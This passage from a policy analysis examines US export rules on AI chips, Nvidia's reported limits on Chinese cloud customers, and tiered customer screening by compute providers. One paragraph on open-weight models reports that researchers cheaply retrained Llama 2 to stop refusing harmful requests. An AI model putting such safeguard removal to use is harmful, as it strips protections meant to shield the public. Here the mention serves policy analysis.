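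BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A data centre operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. That may be difficult with a company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops large AI models. The same chips can serve both purposes, and the customer could change the job after the operator had approved it.

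Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep those customers. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Foreign companies involved in evasion could be put on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving exports.

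Ordinary export penalties also apply. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and an individual who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. If a company illegally shipped 760 chips worth $30,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be about $46 million, compared with EMTALA's maximum fine of $136,886 per violation. BIS therefore has penalties between a correction plan and a complete cut-off, and CMS largely lacks such penalties.

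A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in return for monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only this destination-based requirement, so an American company's data centre in Singapore would still need a licence under the main provision if it rented too much computing power to Chinese customers.

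### Data centres inside the United States

The November rule almost certainly does not cover a data centre in Virginia that rents American chips to a Chinese company, even though BIS's explanation refers to data centres "wherever located". A company needs a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and under the export regulations an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. Selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia does not fall into any of these categories.

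The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also described its purpose in narrower terms. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and BIS said in its press release that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through third countries. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the target in the same way. The words "wherever located" might matter if chips travelled from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler in Mexico on their way to Texas, because the first leg is between two foreign countries. Nothing in BIS's summary suggests that it meant to cover that case.

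Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely reversing it. BIS has also long held that a company is not exporting when it lets foreigners use ordinary commercial software on an American server, provided they cannot download it. Chinese companies that lose access to chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent chips in the United States. They would be easier to monitor there, but no federal rule requires the provider to identify them, because Commerce never finalized its 2024 proposal.

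The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The Act could fill this gap by letting BIS require a licence for remote use of a chip, even one that had never left the country. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. BIS's November rule may have made the Act seem less urgent, although the rule does not do the same thing.

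### What 12 million TPP amounts to

To find a chip's TPP, multiply the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The limit is therefore equivalent to

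12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A developer training a model seldom gets more than about half of a chip's peak speed. At 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 760 chips together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. President Biden's revoked 2023 order made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer at the limit would reach that level after

10²⁶ ÷ (3.04 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.4 years

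The result does not depend much on the assumptions. Training would take the customer about five years using only 8-bit numbers, or a little over eight years using 16-bit numbers at 50% efficiency. No developer would wait that long, because the chips and the model would both be obsolete by then. The customer in the earlier example, who rented 10,000 chips for 90 days, would be at 13 times BIS's limit.

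The limit is therefore much too low to be aimed only at the largest training runs, but 760 chips still provide substantial computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, on chips with the same TPP as the H100. That training would have taken about five months on 760 of those chips. A company could also use the chips to run finished models. If each copy needed a server with eight chips, 760 chips would run 95 copies at once, and each could serve many users.

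BIS said it wanted to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models. The limit fits that aim, but it better fits a broader aim of restricting China's total supply of computing power. It does not distinguish harmless customers from dangerous ones. It would apply to a Chinese car maker with 800 H100s but not to a criminal group with the same number and a parent company in Dubai, because the United Arab Emirates is not on the arms embargo list.

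The limit applies to capacity at any one time and has no minimum duration, so a customer who rents 800 chips for a week exceeds it, while one who rents 700 for three years does not. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP several times that of the H100, so a few hundred are enough. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour per chip, 300 B300s would cost about $19 million a year. A provider can afford a thorough check on a customer who spends that much.

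BIS's limit happens to be close to the one in the sample clause for federal contracts, which covers customers with 1,000 advanced chips or 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. In that time, 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Data centres abroad therefore already have to identify Chinese customers of roughly the size that the clause would cover. Under the clause, they would also have to identify customers from other countries and ask what the work is for.

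Chinese companies can still split their work across providers. A company might rent 700 chips from each of ten providers whose data centres are not linked, and no exporter would see the total. The rule on linked data centres should make splitting harder for training than for running finished models.

### The terms Nvidia and its distributors set

Nvidia had acted before the rule appeared. In early November 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing five sources, reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers. Its sales staff passed on the requirement verbally, and it applied only to new contracts (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report at the time. The cap applied to all of Nvidia's customers, not only to data centres in Asia, according to ServerNews'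 *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026).

Because Nvidia's cap is a percentage, larger providers can rent more chips to Chinese companies. A provider with 1,000 H100s could rent them only 490, while one with 10,000 could rent them 4,900, more than six times BIS's later limit. Nvidia's cap is stricter than BIS's limit for providers with fewer than about 1,550 H100s and looser for larger ones, where a powerful model is more likely to be trained.

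Distributors went further once the rule took effect. CNBC reported on 26 November that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not supply any neocloud that rented any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

A distributor that supplies a neocloud with a few Chinese customers has to estimate their size, check who owns them and watch for growth, and it risks a large penalty if it gets this wrong. Distributors therefore find it cheaper to refuse all Chinese customers than to screen them. As a result, a Chinese university that wants 20 chips for weather forecasting cannot rent them, even though doing so would be well within the law, and it has nobody to appeal to. Any screening duty that punishes sellers for accepting bad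 customers, but never for rejecting good ones, is likely to produce some blanket refusals.

According to a report by *The Information*, Nvidia then began requiring neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers, with each customer's capacity needs, before it would allocate any chips. It could also reportedly take chips back if the data centre they were meant for fell behind schedule. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* and adds that Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

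| Term | Limit on Chinese customers | Who has to find out about customers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule | No barred users, and a list of customers from eight places | Recipient in China, through the exporter | Condition of an export licence |
| November 2026 rule | A licence above 12,000,000 TPP | Exporter and data centre | Regulation |
| Nvidia's reported cap | 49% of services | Cloud company | Verbal, for new contracts |
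| Distributors' reported refusals | None allowed | Neocloud | Message from the seller |
| Nvidia's reported customer lists | Not stated | Neocloud | Unpublished |

These private terms came quickly and without legislation, which suggests that a screening duty could take effect faster as a condition of chip supply than as a condition of federal contracts. But the terms are known from press reports, and nobody has published evidence of how thoroughly neoclouds check the customers on their lists.

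### What refusing would cost a neocloud

The neocloud in the earlier example had revenue of $5 billion and would lose $10 million of profit a year by giving up its federal contracts. Suppose it has to replace a fifth of its chips each year to keep its revenue, and earns a 40% contribution margin. If its suppliers cut it off, it would lose $1 billion of revenue and $400 million of profit in the first year. If compliance cost $10 million, it would accept screening unless the checks drove away almost a fifth of its sales.

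A neocloud that sold half its capacity to Chinese companies might refuse to obey a complete ban on serving them. In a hypothetical case, obeying would cost it $1 billion of profit a year. Refusing would cost it $400 million in the first year, and this annual loss would grow by $400 million each year as its chips wore out. The total cost of refusing would not exceed the total cost of obeying until the fifth year.

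In practice such a company would probably give in much sooner, because it could rent the chips to someone else. After the rule took effect, thousands of B300s came up for sale, many of them originally intended for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian operators also began looking for American customers. The rental price of a B300 fell by only about 7% in a month. If that is typical, an operator that finds new customers would lose far less than half its revenue.

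Investors reacted more strongly. Faisal reports that between 13 November and the end of the month, shares in Nebius fell by 26.7% and shares in CoreWeave by 19.9%. Lower rental prices hurt every neocloud, including those without Chinese customers. But the fall in share prices is a poor measure of the rule's cost, because Nvidia was also becoming more selective about which neoclouds it would support financially, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned just before the rule appeared and returned a week after it.

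### Nvidia compared with Medicare

For most neoclouds, Nvidia is at least as hard to refuse as Medicare is for a general hospital. Neoclouds need new chips every year, just as hospitals need Medicare payments. The main exceptions are companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon. Nutex could refuse Medicare because it found patients with better insurance, but a neocloud that refused Nvidia would have to find comparable chips while demand for them exceeded supply.

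CMS owes more to the hospitals that depend on it than Nvidia owes to neoclouds. CMS publishes its conditions, applies them to every participating hospital, and gives a hospital the chance to correct a violation. Nvidia gave its cap by word of mouth and can allocate chips as it likes, so a neocloud that it treats unfairly may not learn why its order is late.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the answers. A list of neoclouds' customers would show it which AI developers were growing and which might be ready to try a competitor's chips. It has disclosed up to $32 billion of possible purchasing commitments to neoclouds, which depend on its approval, so it could favour the ones it backs. The Justice Department has launched an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, according to Johnson's (2026) CyberScoop report, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Investigators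 would have an obvious reason to ask about customer lists.

Nvidia also has a financial interest in avoiding strict screening. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue in the following year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Unlike CMS, which loses nothing when a hospital treats another uninsured patient, Nvidia loses a sale when a provider turns away a large customer and orders fewer chips. It therefore has a reason to screen only enough to satisfy the government. The 49% cap, which would have let the largest providers keep thousands of chips for Chinese companies, looks like that kind of compromise.

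Nvidia is therefore useful for passing the screening duty on to its customers, but unsuitable for defining it. The government could write the standard and require exporters to include it in their sales contracts. Neoclouds could then send their customer lists to BIS or an independent auditor, which would tell Nvidia only whether the neocloud had passed. This would keep the leverage of chip supply without showing Nvidia's sales staff the customer lists.

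### From nationality to dangerous use

All these terms, apart from a few in the January rule, depend mainly on where a customer comes from. Nationality is easier to check than purpose, but it is a poor guide to who might use AI to design a weapon or attack a power grid.

Export law would allow conditions based on use, at least for chips that go abroad. BIS already restricts exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and the January rule applies these restrictions to remote users. November's recommender exemption also depends on what the customer does. BIS could require a licence for any data centre abroad that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a single customer of any nationality, then exempt data centres that run approved checks. Similarly, American companies already avoid the licence for Malaysia and the four other countries by filing reports.

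Such a rule would be on fairly firm legal ground. The 2018 Act authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers for reasons of national security and foreign policy, including limiting the spread of weapons of mass destruction. BIS justified the November rule partly on the grounds that advanced models could help people develop such weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and those dangers are not specific to Chinese companies. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule. The legal basis would be weaker for risks with no clear link to security, such as a careless developer training a model that nobody can control, though BIS might argue that this too threatens the country.

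A use-based export condition would still miss a customer in Virginia, whatever their nationality, because no chip crosses a border. The Act restricts what Americans do anywhere to support certain weapons programmes. An American provider that knew a customer was using its chips to design a biological weapon would already need a licence to continue, and BIS would presumably refuse it. But this restriction applies only when the provider knows about the use, and it does not require the provider to check. Congress would still have to pass a direct order or a contract condition to require screening of large customers inside the United States.

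Use-based conditions would also bring back the problem that providers can tell training from other work better than they can tell a vaccine model from a pathogen model. BIS could partly address this by asking customers for a written statement of purpose, with penalties for lying, and requiring a closer look only at those whose usage did not match their statement. Allies might object, because a worldwide check would make a data centre operator in Norway question a French company on behalf of the US government. The AI Diffusion Rule also applied worldwide, and the Trump administration abandoned it amid protests from industry and American partners.

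### Objections from industry, experts and China

Cloud companies' most immediate complaint is lost sales. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a prediction that Nvidia's cap "will definitely hurt business". Nvidia made a strategic version of this argument in its reply to the 49% report, saying that America cannot win the AI race unless its infrastructure wins worldwide. On this view, Chinese developers who lose access to American chips will buy Chinese ones, and American companies will lose income and influence.

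This objection has some merit, but the evidence from November points to a smaller loss than the industry feared. Rental prices fell only modestly, and buyers elsewhere were still waiting for chips. Jefferies' estimate is hard to reconcile with a shortage unless Nvidia could not redirect many of the chips. Beijing had also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres a year earlier, so it was already moving towards domestic suppliers. The objection is stronger over several years, when supply may catch up with demand and Chinese chips may improve.

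Morrison Foerster raises a fairness problem. In the November rule, BIS made several assertions about the legal status of past data centre projects that served Chinese companies, and the firm calls these "significant but contestable". An operator that had relied on BIS's published opinions since 2009 might find that BIS now doubts its old contracts were legal. The 90-day period helps with future services but does not settle what happens to a company that acted on the earlier advice. BIS could address this by promising not to penalise past rentals that followed its opinions.

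Others questioned how the government made the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to Stan. BIS's specialists know the chips and the companies, and would have been the most likely to notice that "companies" and "an entity" might lead to different totals. BIS also put the rule into force without asking for comments first. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign new contracts or move their work. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can still amend the text.

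Smugglers can also get round any condition on legal sales. Prosecutors charged several senior employees of Super Micro, a server maker, with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. Closing the rental market may make smuggling more profitable, since some companies that used to rent will want to buy. But a smuggler has to find, hide and maintain the chips, usually without the manufacturer's support, and BIS can stop future supplies to a data centre it catches. Renting was far more convenient than smuggling for a company that needs thousands of connected chips, so the rule should raise its costs even if some chips still get through.

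The Chinese government objects to the discrimination. Its foreign ministry called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" after the report about Nvidia's cap, and China later threatened countermeasures over the November rule. A condition that applied to every large customer would partly answer the complaint about discrimination. It would probably not satisfy Beijing, because BIS would keep the restrictions on Chinese companies, but it would give other governments less reason to see customer screening as a weapon in a trade dispute.

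## Differences in customers and the computing that escapes screening

If cloud providers had to screen every large customer, whatever its nationality, they would mostly be checking companies they already know well, whereas emergency departments mostly see strangers. Americans made about 155 million emergency visits in 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or roughly 85 a day for each of the country's 5,000 or so emergency departments.

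Some of those patients could go elsewhere. Robert Behounek did when the Nutex hospital asked him to pay first, but he had to drive there with heart failure. An unconscious patient can't compare hospitals, and people can't treat their own heart attacks at home. EMTALA is valuable because a refused patient may have no good alternative.

A refused cloud customer has more choices than a patient refused by an emergency department. A small customer can open an account with another company in minutes. A large one may need months to negotiate a new contract, but it may have enough money to build its own data centre. The effect of screening therefore depends on where refused customers can go.

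### Who sells computing power and who buys it

The table shows how Haranas ranks the main sellers for the third quarter of 2026. The last column shows which of them also compete with their AI customers.

| Company | Share of world cloud infrastructure spending | Develops large AI models itself |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 19% | Yes |
| Google | 16% | Yes |
| Oracle | 4% | No |
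| Alibaba | 4% | Yes |
| SpaceX, including xAI | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2% | Yes |
| CoreWeave | 2% | No |

Amazon's share fell three percentage points in a year and Google's rose three. The figures cover ordinary websites and databases as well as AI, so they probably understate how much neoclouds matter for AI chips.

The hyperscalers have millions of customers, but a neocloud may depend on two or three. One customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's $3.66 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and another provided 24%, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an investment newsletter's guide to the company's filings. CoreWeave depends less on a single buyer than it did a year earlier, when its largest customer provided 67% of revenue. Nebius's largest customer provided 33% of its revenue.

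CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letters, which it may reassign between quarters. But CoreWeave (2026) told investors that it expected OpenAI and Meta to be significant customers. OpenAI had committed up to $6.5 billion under one order running to 2031, and Meta about $21 billion under another running to 2032. Several of CoreWeave's largest competitors also rent chips from it and may rent them out again.

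Large customers also help finance neoclouds. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in advance payments in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). A neocloud that refused such a customer could lose income from its existing chips and some of the money to buy new ones.

### Judging a customer the provider depends on

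A hospital has a financial incentive to avoid patients who cannot pay, but one uninsured patient makes little difference to its accounts. A nurse, doctor or receptionist usually decides whether to send that patient away. At a neocloud, the chief executive would probably decide whether to refuse the largest customer, and the company's survival might depend on that decision.

A provider that thought only about money would refuse a dangerous customer if

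probability of discovery × penalty > profit lost by refusing

CoreWeave's largest customer brings in about $1.1 billion a quarter, or $4.4 billion a year. At the 40% contribution margin assumed in earlier examples, CoreWeave would lose about $1.8 billion a year in profit by refusing this customer. If inspectors had a one in ten chance of discovering a breach, the penalty would have to exceed $17.6 billion to deter it, which is more than CoreWeave's annual revenue at its current rate. Even if renting the chips to someone else replaced half the lost profit, the penalty would have to be almost $9 billion.

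No plausible fine is that large, so inspectors would have to make discovery much more likely. They could review the file of every very large customer, since each provider has so few.

EMTALA's comparability test would also work badly for these customers. A court can compare a hospital's examination of one patient with chest pain to its examinations of hundreds of others. CoreWeave has only one customer that provides 30% of its revenue, so it has no usual procedure for such customers. An auditor could compare that customer's file with those of smaller customers, but the differences might have innocent explanations.

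Cloud providers face another conflict when they own part of a customer they would have to screen. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% when Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after it reorganised in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

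Anthropic's securities filings show how much business is at stake. By November 2026 the company had signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It must pay at least $276.2 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The table spreads each provider's minimum evenly over its contract and compares the annual amount with the provider's cloud revenue, annualized from the third quarter.

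| Provider | Minimum from Anthropic | Period | Average per year | Share of current cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2026 to 2033 | $16.5 billion | 13% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 2026 to 2036 | $11.0 billion | 6% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 2026 to 2033 | $6.7 billion | 5% |

On these figures, Anthropic alone is probably worth more to Google's cloud business than the whole federal government. Anthropic's share of that business will shrink if Google keeps growing, but Anthropic may spend more than the minimum.

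Amazon's shares in Anthropic matter more to it than Anthropic's payments for computing. If Amazon suspended Anthropic's access over a suspicious training run and Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper, more than a year of minimum payments. Google has a further interest in Anthropic's sales because it can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

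The long contracts do help screening in one way, because a customer that dislikes the questions cannot easily leave. Anthropic can cancel its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. A screening law would need to state that a lawful suspension is not a breach, or a customer under investigation could cite the suspension as grounds to cancel.

Amazon and Google cannot outvote Anthropic's managers, because their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company controlled by its co-founders has 50.1% of the general voting power. This limits the investors' influence over Anthropic, but they still profit when it does well.

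Anthropic's cloud suppliers are also its competitors, so they could be biased against it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first and learn things about its operations that would help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google sells its Gemini models to many businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. A screening duty would give Google a reason to ask Anthropic what it planned to train next, and a possible excuse for delay. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she led the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

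Medicare law has a better precedent for this problem than EMTALA. Under the Stark law, first passed in 1989, doctors generally may not refer Medicare patients for certain services to a business in which they have a financial interest. Congress did not rely on doctors to judge whether their investments had influenced them. An independent reviewer could likewise assess any large customer that accounts for at least 10% of a cloud provider's revenue or in which the provider owns at least a 5% stake. The ownership test would have to count non-voting shares, or it would miss Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. The reviewer could also keep the customer's plans from the provider's own AI teams.

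### Developers with their own data centres

A duty that applied only when one company rented chips to another would miss some of the most powerful AI developers, including Google, because they run their own chips. Meta told investors in January 2026 to expect $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI. By 2025 xAI had installed about 200,000 Nvidia chips at its first large site in Memphis, 200 times the limit in the sample clause.

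The boundary between customers and internal users would be arbitrary. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed between May and October 2026 to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini. SpaceX would therefore have to screen Anthropic but not its own AI division, even if both used the same kind of chip.

Other developers are moving in the same direction. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, Anthropic will use data centres that outside partners provide and manage, and it has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors, and nothing suggests that it is trying to avoid screening. But a rule would have to specify whether a developer that leases a whole data centre is a customer or its own provider.

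Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider already covers companies that supply their own computing, but a company learns nothing by checking its own identity. For these companies, the useful part of screening is that an outside party learns what they are training.

BIS came close to requiring this in September 2024, when it proposed quarterly reports from companies that trained very large models or owned very large groups of connected chips. The threshold for a group of chips was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵. BIS never finalised the proposal, which was based on a 2023 order that has since been revoked.

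The nearest existing remedy is to regulate the developer. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and the model falls under the Act. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These rules apply whether or not a developer rents its computing, so it cannot avoid them by building its own data centre. But if it does build one, the regulator has no cloud company's records to check the developer's reports against. The regulator could instead ask the chip maker how many chips the developer had bought, or an electricity company how much power the site used.

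### Foreign providers and resellers

Alibaba had 4% of the world cloud market in the third quarter, and six other Chinese companies had about 1% each, for a total of roughly a tenth. An American screening law would not bind their data centres in China, and a condition on American chips would affect these companies less as they bought more Chinese ones. Chinese law already makes online services verify their users' real identities, so Alibaba probably knows who its customers are, but that helps the Chinese government, not the American one.

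Providers in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia are easier to reach because most of them need Nvidia's chips. Export licences for those chips could require them to screen customers, though a government with equivalent rules of its own would probably be more willing to cooperate. If governments agreed to accept each other's checks, a French company would not have to prove its identity separately to providers in France, Norway and the United States.

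Nobody publishes a total for resold computing, but there is good evidence that resellers have hidden the final customer. In August 2024 Reuters examined more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. In one legal purchase, Shenzhen University paid such an intermediary about $28,000 for an account with access to advanced Nvidia chips.

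A $28,000 purchase is small, and Amazon could have treated it as one of many ordinary orders from the intermediary. The best remedy is to make resellers run the same checks and add up each final customer's use, as Commerce proposed in 2024. Providers could also limit how much computing a reseller may offer until an auditor has inspected its records. Adding up use would be hardest for online marketplaces that rent out chips belonging to many small owners, since no single owner can see a customer's total use.

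Large legitimate customers also divide their work among cloud providers. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chips at different providers, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Each provider therefore sees only part of what Anthropic is doing. A regulator would have to combine the providers' records even if no customer tried to evade the limit.

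### Stolen accounts and jobs that need few chips

A thief who takes over a verified customer's account avoids the identity check. Google reported in 2021 that 86% of 50 recently compromised accounts on its cloud were being used to mine cryptocurrency, so thieves valued the computing power as well as the data. In 2024 Sysdig, a security company, described attackers who used stolen cloud passwords to run AI models at the victim's expense, which it estimated could exceed $46,000 a day.

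That would pay for about 270 Nvidia B300 chips at the late-November rental price, well below the sample clause's limit of 1,000. A thief would also find it hard to use thousands of chips for weeks without the victim noticing the bill. The best protection against stolen accounts is therefore ordinary security, such as a second login step, spending alerts and a limit on how many advanced chips an account can rent without approval from the provider's staff. Such limits would also help against customers who pass the check and then sell their login details.

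Screening for large computing jobs does even less to control the use of models that already exist. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A B300 chip has more than enough memory and would cost about $1,200 to rent for a week. A user could also buy a suitable computer and not need a cloud provider.

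A user may also be able to remove the developer's safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a version of Meta's Llama 2 so that it no longer refused harmful requests. Llama 2 was far less capable than today's models, so the experiment is better evidence of the cost of removing safeguards than of the harm that would follow.

Compute providers cannot usefully screen for jobs this small, because they resemble the work of thousands of students and businesses. The alternatives are to test models before their developers publish the weights, and to strengthen protections at the point where someone tries to cause harm. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an example of the latter, and it applies whichever model the customer used. Compute screening is still relevant to the next generation of models, because someone has to train each one before anyone can download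 it.

### India's order of 2022

India has tried to make providers of all sizes verify their customers. On 28 April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an order covering data centres, cloud companies, virtual private server companies and virtual private network (VPN) services. A VPN sends a customer's internet traffic through another server, which hides the customer's internet address from the websites they visit.

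The order requires these companies to record each customer's verified name, address and contact number, who owns the customer, the internet addresses the customer used, and the period and purpose of the service. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. A company that does not comply can face criminal penalties. The order sets no minimum customer size or computing power, so it applies to a student renting one small server.

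VPN companies objected most strongly, because many promise not to keep records of their customers' activity. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in June 2022, and Proton VPN followed in September. CERT-In exempted VPNs that companies run for their own staff, but it only postponed the verification requirement, until 25 September.

Several of the departing companies then offered "virtual" Indian locations, which gave customers an Indian internet address through servers in places such as Singapore. Indian customers could keep using the services, but the servers were harder for Indian investigators to reach. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that Apple and Google had removed several VPN apps from their Indian app stores after a government demand. India thus had to pressure the app stores to reach companies that had moved their servers.

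Large cloud companies stayed in India. Amazon opened a second group of Indian data centres, in Hyderabad, in November 2022, and the following May announced plans to invest another $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030. This is encouraging for compute screening, because AI data centres are expensive to move and their customers rarely pay for anonymity. Complying with the order may still have been expensive, since Amazon may have considered the Indian market worth the cost.

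There is little evidence that the records have prevented attacks. CERT-In counted about 1.39 million security incidents in 2022 and 2.04 million in 2024, but the same order required companies to report incidents within six hours, so part of the increase may come from better reporting. India does not appear to have published the number of investigations in which a customer record identified an attacker, which would be a more useful figure.

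Smaller companies had fewer ways to absorb the cost. SnTHostings, a small Indian web hosting company, challenged the order in the Delhi High Court in September 2022, arguing that CERT-In had exceeded its powers. Unlike ExpressVPN, a local hosting company could not easily move abroad and keep serving its customers.

### Costs to ordinary customers and how to reduce them

Suppose a small provider has $5 million of annual revenue and 20,000 customers, 100 of whom rent eight or more advanced chips at once. If verifying a customer costs $20, verifying all of them would cost $400,000, or 8% of revenue, while verifying only those 100 would cost $2,000. None of its customers could be renting 1,000 B300 chips all year, since that would cost about $63 million, far more than the provider's revenue.

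Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition for much the same reason, because only providers able to support very large AI jobs would have the heaviest duties. This argument is convincing for small web hosts, but less so for a new neocloud that wins one very large customer and suddenly needs a compliance team. A government might therefore share standard forms and software with smaller providers.

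Privacy is a problem at any size. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to rent a server without giving a government their name, and a provider that stores passport copies gives hackers something to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed identity documents that about 70,000 users had supplied to prove their age. A provider could reduce this risk by having a specialist company verify the document and keeping only the result, though the specialist would then need strong security.

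The checks could become stricter as customers rent more computing. In the following scheme, the upper limit comes from the sample clause and the lower one is illustrative.

| Customer | Check | Records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 advanced chips | Valid payment and automatic fraud detection | Ordinary billing records |
| 8 to 999 chips | Legal identity and government lists | Result of the check, without copies of documents |
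| 1,000 or more chips, or more than 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | Identity, owners and purpose, repeated yearly | Full file for auditors |
| Large customer on which the provider depends, or which it partly owns | The same, with an independent reviewer | Full file for the reviewer |

Most academics would stay in the first two groups. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that only about one in ten had access to Nvidia's H100 chips. An extra form would still be a nuisance before a paper deadline, but few academics would need to explain a training run to an auditor.

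A university could trigger screening unintentionally, because hundreds of researchers may share one account and together rent more than 1,000 chips. The university knows its staff and students, so the provider could treat it like a reseller and let it verify its own users. It would report only individual projects that exceeded the limit. A physicist using 20 chips would have no extra paperwork, and a project using 2,000 would get the same check as a company renting that many.
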